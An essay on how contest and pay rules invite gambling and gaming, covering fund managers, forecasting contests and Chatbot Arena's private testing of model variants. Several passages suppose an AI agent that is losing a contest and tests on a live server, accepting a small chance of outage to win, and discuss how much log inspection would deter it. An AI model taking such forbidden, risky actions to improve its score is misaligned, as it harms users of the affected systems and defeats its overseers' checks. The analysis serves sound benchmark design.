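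Rewarding competitors for each point requires a score on which a point means about the same at every level. Such a score is easy to devise for a program's speed but hard for a travel plan, so Zhang and colleagues used ranks instead of individual scores. An organiser can also reward both winning and points, as KataGo's developer did by adding a small reward for score to a large one for winning.

### Imitating skill with a small chance of ruin

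Paying for results creates another problem if the person who takes the risk can't lose much. *Gaming Performance Fees by Portfolio Managers* (Foster and Young, 2010) shows that unskilled managers can copy a skilled manager's record by accepting a small chance of ruin, and so collect much of the money that investors intend for skilled managers.

Suppose cash earns nothing and a skilled manager makes exactly 10% every year. An unskilled manager can place a fair bet each year that multiplies his fund by 1.1 with probability 10/11 and wipes it out otherwise. He can approximate this bet by selling options, which earns a small premium in most years and loses a huge amount in a few. He has a 62% chance of surviving five years, and if he does, his returns are identical to the skilled manager's.

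The table assumes that each manages $100 million and earns 20% of any profit after five years.

| | Skilled manager | Unskilled manager |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Chance of reaching $161 million | 100% | 62% |
| Average fee | $12.2 million | $7.6 million |
| Investors' average gain after fees | $48.8 million | −$7.6 million |

Investors here already postpone the bonus for five years, and the delay doesn't help. A clawback, which lets investors recover bonuses they have already paid, wouldn't help either, because a manager whose fund collapses has not yet received a bonus.

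A fine would have to be $20 million to make the bet unprofitable. The manager would need to deposit that money in advance, since he might not have it after a collapse. The skilled manager could instead invest the $20 million himself and make $12.2 million in five years, exactly the amount of his fee. A deposit large enough to deter the unskilled manager therefore leaves the skilled one with no reason to take the job.

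The example fits Foster and Young's conclusion that no pay scheme can separate skilled from unskilled managers based on returns alone. They argue that postponed bonuses and clawbacks will fail unless investors can also see what managers hold and how they trade. *The Hedge Fund Game* (Young and Foster, 2008), an earlier version of their paper, concludes that making managers hold a stake in their own funds would not solve the whole problem because of the derivatives market, presumably because managers can use derivatives to bet against their own stake.

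A developer who judges AI agents only by their results has the same problem. In the online shop example, an agent that tests on the live server will usually keep a clean record for many contests and win more of them than a careful agent.

### A measure that late gambles don't improve

Many standard measures of fund performance reward managers for changing their risk. Guasoni and colleagues (2011) worked out how to maximise alpha, the return a fund appears to earn beyond what its market exposure explains. The best strategy is a variant of holding the benchmark and selling options on it, which takes no skill at choosing investments.

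Goetzmann, Ingersoll and colleagues (2007), in *Portfolio Performance Manipulation and Manipulation-proof Performance Measures*, derived a measure that a manager cannot raise in this way without having better information than the market:

Θ = ln(average of [(1 + r)/(1 + f)]^(1 − ρ)) / ((1 − ρ) × Δt)

Here r is the fund's return in each period, f is the return on cash, Δt is the length of a period in years, and ρ sets how heavily the measure penalises variation. When ρ is 2, the term inside the average is (1 + f)/(1 + r), and a smaller average gives a higher Θ.

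Suppose cash earns nothing. At midyear, a manager can hold cash until December or bet on a coin flip that gains or loses 20%. With ρ = 2 and two half-year periods, the measure has the following values.

| First half | Holds cash | Takes the flip: wins | Takes the flip: loses | Average with the flip |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Down 10% | −10.8% | +5.6% | −33.2% | −13.8% |
| Up 10% | +9.3% | +27.6% | −15.3% | +6.1% |

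The flip lowers her score by about three points on average, whether she is up or down. Each half-year has its own term in the average, so her result in the first half doesn't change which choice is better in the second. A 20% loss adds 0.25 to the second term, while a 20% gain subtracts only 0.17.

This protection disappears if investors reward the manager with the highest Θ. Suppose a manager is down 10% and her rival has held cash all year, which gives him a Θ of zero. She will certainly lose to him if she holds cash, but will beat him half the time if she takes the flip.

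It also can't reflect a disaster that hasn't happened yet. After five lucky years, the unskilled manager in the earlier example has a Θ of 9.5%, the same as the skilled manager's.

### Forecasting contests that pay only the winner

Researchers have designed a contest that solves the same problem in forecasting. Under a common rule, a forecaster who gives an event a probability of y scores 1 − (1 − y)² if the event happens and 1 − y² if it doesn't. Her expected score is highest when she states the probability she believes, so an organiser who pays in proportion to the score should get honest forecasts.

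When only the top scorer wins, a forecaster can improve her chance of winning by exaggerating, as an example in *Incentive-Compatible Forecasting Competitions* (Witkowski, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) shows. Ann thinks an event has an 80% chance, and Ben will say 90%. If Ann says 80%, she beats him only if the event doesn't happen, so by her own estimate she has a 20% chance of winning. If she says 95%, she beats him whenever it does happen, which raises her chance to 80% but slightly lowers her average score. Lichtendahl and Winkler (2007), in *Probability Elicitation, Scoring Rules, and Competition Among Forecasters*, find that a forecaster who wants to beat another should typically exaggerate towards zero or one.

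Contestants do aim for the prize. Kaggle, which runs machine learning contests, holds one each year on a college basketball tournament. Andrew Landgraf, who won in 2017, modelled both the games and his competitors' likely submissions, then searched for the entry with the best chance of finishing in the top five.

*Who has the best probabilities?* (MacKay, 2025) describes a similar contest on the 2010 football World Cup, held in MacKay's mathematics department at York. He led with a few games left, so he submitted more cautious probabilities than his own calculations gave. They turned out to be almost exactly the bookmakers' odds, which his closest rival had been submitting. Without knowing it, MacKay had matched his rival's forecasts, as a leading sailor matches a rival's moves to protect a lead. After 2014 the department switched to a score that falls to minus infinity when a forecaster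 rules out something that then happens. Some players still put all their probability on one outcome towards the end, since a player who cares only about winning is no worse off at minus infinity than losing narrowly.

A winner-only contest can also pick a less accurate forecaster even when nobody exaggerates on purpose. Aldous (2019), in *A Prediction Tournament Paradox*, simulated a contest with 300 forecasters and 100 questions. The forecasters' typical errors were spread evenly from 0 to 30 percentage points. The winner was most likely to rank around 100th in accuracy, and the very best forecasters never won.

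Suppose the true probability is 50% on all 100 questions, and forecasters are scored by their total squared error, so lower is better. A perfect forecaster scores exactly 25. Someone who randomly answers 40% or 60% on each question has an expected score of 26, with a standard deviation of about 1, and so has a 15% chance of beating the perfect forecaster. If ten people forecast this way, there is about an 80% chance that at least one of them will. The best forecasters give nearly the same answers and get nearly the same score, while mediocre forecasters' answers and scores vary more, so a few of them can beat the best by luck.

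The effect weakens if even the best forecasters make sizeable errors. Aldous also notes that he assumed independent errors, whereas real forecasters read the same news and tend to be wrong in the same direction, which would leave fewer lucky outliers.

### Choosing the winner by lottery

Witkowski and colleagues prove that no contest with a fixed rule for picking the winner can always make an honest forecast strictly better for the forecaster than any other. The rule can produce only finitely many results, but a forecaster can choose among infinitely many probabilities, so some changes to her forecast don't affect whether she wins.

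Their solution is a weighted lottery. It borrows from Kilgour and Gerchak (2004), in *Elicitation of Probabilities Using Competitive Scoring Rules*, who pay each forecaster her margin over the others' average. In a contest with n forecasters and one question,

chance of winning = 1/n + (own score − average score of the others)/n

The scores lie between 0 and 1, so these chances are never negative, and they add up to 1. In the example with Ben, Ann expects a 50.5% chance of winning if she says 80% and a 49.4% chance if she says 95%. Reporting honestly is now her best choice, whatever the other forecasters say and however she feels about risk.

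The lottery picks a winner almost at random. With 300 forecasters, nobody's chance of winning can exceed 2 in 300. For a contest with many independent questions, Witkowski and colleagues therefore hold a separate lottery on each question and give the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The most accurate forecaster's chance of winning the prize approaches certainty as the number of questions grows.

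With lotteries, the better forecaster's chance of winning grows slowly with the number of questions. MacKay estimates that under plain scoring, a forecaster who is always 10 points off has a 16% chance of outscoring a perfect one over 100 questions, and a 2% chance over 400. On questions with even odds, the perfect forecaster would win each lottery against this rival only 50.5% of the time. A lottery contest would therefore need about 10,000 questions to be as reliable as plain scoring is with 100, and about 40,000 to be as reliable as it is with 400. Few human contests could include that many, but a benchmark for AI systems might.

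Organisers can also give more prizes or, as Zhang and colleagues do, reward every place, which gives average competitors less reason to gamble. But spreading prizes may reduce both effort and publicity. Kim and colleagues found that a single top prize usually produces the most effort, and Witkowski and colleagues doubt that Netflix's contest for the best film recommendations would have attracted so much attention without its single prize of $1 million.

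### More rounds and hidden standings

An organiser might replace one long contest with many short rounds and add up the scores. Luck then matters less, but the effect on gambling is more complicated. Suppose Ben outscores Ann by an average of 0.3 points a round, and that margin has a spread of 1 point in any single round.

| Rounds | Ann's chance of winning | Her chance if she doubles the spread |
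| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 38% | 44% |
| 25 | 7% | 23% |
| 100 | 0.1% | 7% |
| 400 | Almost 0% | 0.1% |

Ann has more to gain from gambling in a 25-round contest than in a single round, because she could win a single round without gambling but would probably lose the longer contest. Only a contest of hundreds of rounds makes the gamble nearly useless. Weak competitors may therefore have the most reason to gamble in contests of moderate length.

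Dividing a competition into rounds may work better when competitors expect to keep earning from later rounds. *The economics of hedge funds* models a manager who is indifferent to risk but loses all future fees if her fund closes. She borrows less after poor results to keep the fund open. An AI agent has no such reason for caution unless its instructions or training make later rounds matter to it. Some tasks also can't be divided, such as running a business for a year, because a one-day test would measure something different.

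Hiding the standings stops competitors from reacting to them, as it did in the experiments by Dijk and colleagues and by Kirchler and colleagues. For an AI agent, the organiser can leave the leaderboard out of the prompt. But hiding the standings reduces motivation, at least for people. In Charness and colleagues' experiment, participants worked harder on average when they knew how they compared with others.

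MacKay recommends that forecasters submit all their forecasts in advance, so that nobody can respond to the standings. This prevents late gambles but doesn't make forecasts honest, because exaggerating can improve a forecaster's chance of winning from the first question. Kaggle's entrants already submit predictions for every possible pairing, and Landgraf still built his entry to finish in the top five. With Witkowski and colleagues' lotteries, the organiser doesn't need to hide anything if the questions are unrelated and the organiser draws the winners only after the last forecast.

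### Penalising the act

None of these changes deals with harm to others that the score doesn't count. An agent paid for faster software still has a reason to test on the live server if that finds improvements sooner. Outages are rare, so the threat of disqualification after one barely deters the agent. The organiser could instead disqualify any agent that uses the live server, even if it causes no outage.

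That rule works only if the organiser inspects enough agents. If the organiser reads the logs of a random share of agents, the gamble no longer improves the odds of the agent that was one point behind once that share exceeds a quarter. For an agent two points behind, using the live server would raise the chance of winning from 2.3% to 5.5%, and the organiser would have to inspect 58% of agents to deter it. Deterring agents that are almost sure to lose requires either near-certain inspection or a penalty worse than losing.

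Work in finance theory supports restricting actions as well as rewarding results. *Portfolio Performance and Agency* analyses the best contract for a manager who can work to improve her forecasts of the market. The contract must restrict her trading, because otherwise she can undo the effect of her performance fee. For instance, if investors double her share of the margin over a benchmark, she can halve her bets and face the same pay as before.

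Organisers of AI contests have an advantage over investors because they can usually record everything an agent does, but interpreting the record is harder. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* reports that in October 2026 its ranking of AI agents stopped using fixed rules to spot failed commands, because the rules had flagged correct tests as failures and missed some real errors. Arena replaced them with a language model that considers what each command was for. A fixed rule against harmful acts would have the same problem, and it would miss any harmful act that its writers had not thought of.

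### Testing many variants in private

Developers can exploit a leaderboard even if none of their models is a gamble. Chatbot Arena shows users two anonymous answers to the same prompt, asks which is better, and turns the votes into a score for each model. A developer can submit several versions of a model under false names, see their scores, and publish only the highest. If 27 versions are equally good and their measured scores differ only by luck, the highest score will on average be two standard deviations above the versions' true level.

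*The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) examined records of two million comparisons and found that Meta tested 27 private versions before releasing Llama 4, while Google tested 10 and academic laboratories tested none. Several of the researchers work for Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard, and they disclose this.

As a test, they also submitted two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Two different versions of a larger model scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models between them.

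Arena, as the organisers now call themselves, replied that the identical copies' margins of error overlapped, so the difference was ordinary noise. That is true, but it doesn't answer the criticism, because a developer who publishes only the best score turns noise into an advantage. Arena has a stronger case about the size of that advantage. Singh and colleagues report a simulated gain of about 50 points from 20 versions in one passage and about 100 points from 10 versions in another. Arena points out that the result depends on a spread they chose arbitrarily. Its own estimate is about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes.

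Each figure implies a spread between versions, and therefore a gain from publishing the best of 27.

| Basis | Implied spread | Gain from the best of 27 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Arena's estimate | 5 points | 10 points |
| Margin of error on the identical copies | 11 points | 21 points |
| Singh and colleagues' simulation, 20 versions | 27 points | 54 points |
| Singh and colleagues' simulation, 10 versions | 65 points | 130 points |

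(These figures assume that scores follow a bell curve.)

The first two rows rest on actual votes, so a gain of 10 to 20 points from luck alone seems most plausible. The simulation also lets versions differ in true quality, and choosing a better version is a real gain. Arena makes this point in defence of private testing, but it holds only to the extent that a higher Arena score means a better model. When an adapted version of Llama 4 appeared on the leaderboard in April 2025, the organisers said Meta should have made clear that it had customised the model to please voters (statement quoted in Willison, 2025).

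Singh and colleagues made five recommendations. Two were that Arena publish every score, including those of private versions, and that it limit each developer to perhaps three private versions at a time. Arena has adopted neither. Its rules of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, still let developers test several versions before release, see the results privately and withdraw versions.

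LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy* of September 2025 already marked scores based on votes from before a model's release as preliminary until enough new votes arrived. The 2026 rules let a developer list a model shortly before its release, but only with written confirmation that the public version will be identical. Under them, nobody can stop the testing of a public model once it begins. Popular models no longer automatically appear in more comparisons, but Arena can still show new and leading models more often.

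Outside Arena, organisers can correct published scores for luck. Xu, Thomadsen and colleagues (*SOTA or Luck?*, 2026) repeatedly draw smaller samples of a benchmark's tasks and rank the models on each one, which shows how much being ranked first inflates a score. They subtract that amount and group models whose order is uncertain into tiers. Their method assumes a fixed set of models, so it can't correct for versions that a developer tested but never published.

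Fresh votes can correct a score inflated by luck, because a version that was lucky in the first votes is no more likely than any other to be lucky again. The correction is complete only if Arena drops the old votes. If it combines 2,000 old votes with 2,000 new ones, a model that gained 20 points by luck keeps about 10 of them.
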